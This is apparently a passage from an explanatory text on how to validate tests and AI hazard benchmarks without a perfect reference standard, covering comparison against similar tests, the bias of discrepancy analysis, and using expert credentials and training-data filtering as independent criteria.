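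Similar tests can be evaluated against one another without any test being part of its own standard. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* evaluated four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea by comparing each with the other three, counting a sample as infected if at least two of those three were positive. This removes incorporation bias. However, all four tests detect genetic material, so traces left over from a cured infection might cause false positives on all of them.

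Researchers can also spoil a good second criterion by applying it only where the test and the first criterion disagree, which statisticians call discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, says that experts generally advise against this because it gives biased results. A worthless benchmark would agree with the labels of 100 models about half the time. If researchers rechecked only the 50 disagreements and changed a fifth of those labels, ten more models would match the benchmark, and agreement would rise from 50% to 60%. If they had rechecked all 100, about ten of the labels that originally matched would also have changed, and agreement would have stayed at 50%. Researchers who run recovery tests should therefore include models whose scores look right as well as those whose scores look odd.

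For hazard benchmarks, accuracy on withheld, new and reworded questions is a poor set of criteria, because a model that goes wrong on the topic would do badly on all three. Experts' credentials and filtered training data are a better pair. A test of exam skill might separate experts from novices, but it should not separate a filtered model from an otherwise identical unfiltered model if the filter left exam skill alone. A benchmark that passes both checks is therefore harder to dismiss than one that passes either check twice.

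Desai and colleagues warn that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks, whatever each is supposed to measure. This problem is particularly hard to avoid when comparing different models. A strong model will tend to beat a weak one on a hazard benchmark, on protein design and on a quiz about medieval history, so agreement between the hazard benchmark and protein design may have little to do with hazard. Training the same model with and without the relevant documents largely removes this problem, which is a good reason to accept a filter that shares the benchmark's source papers.
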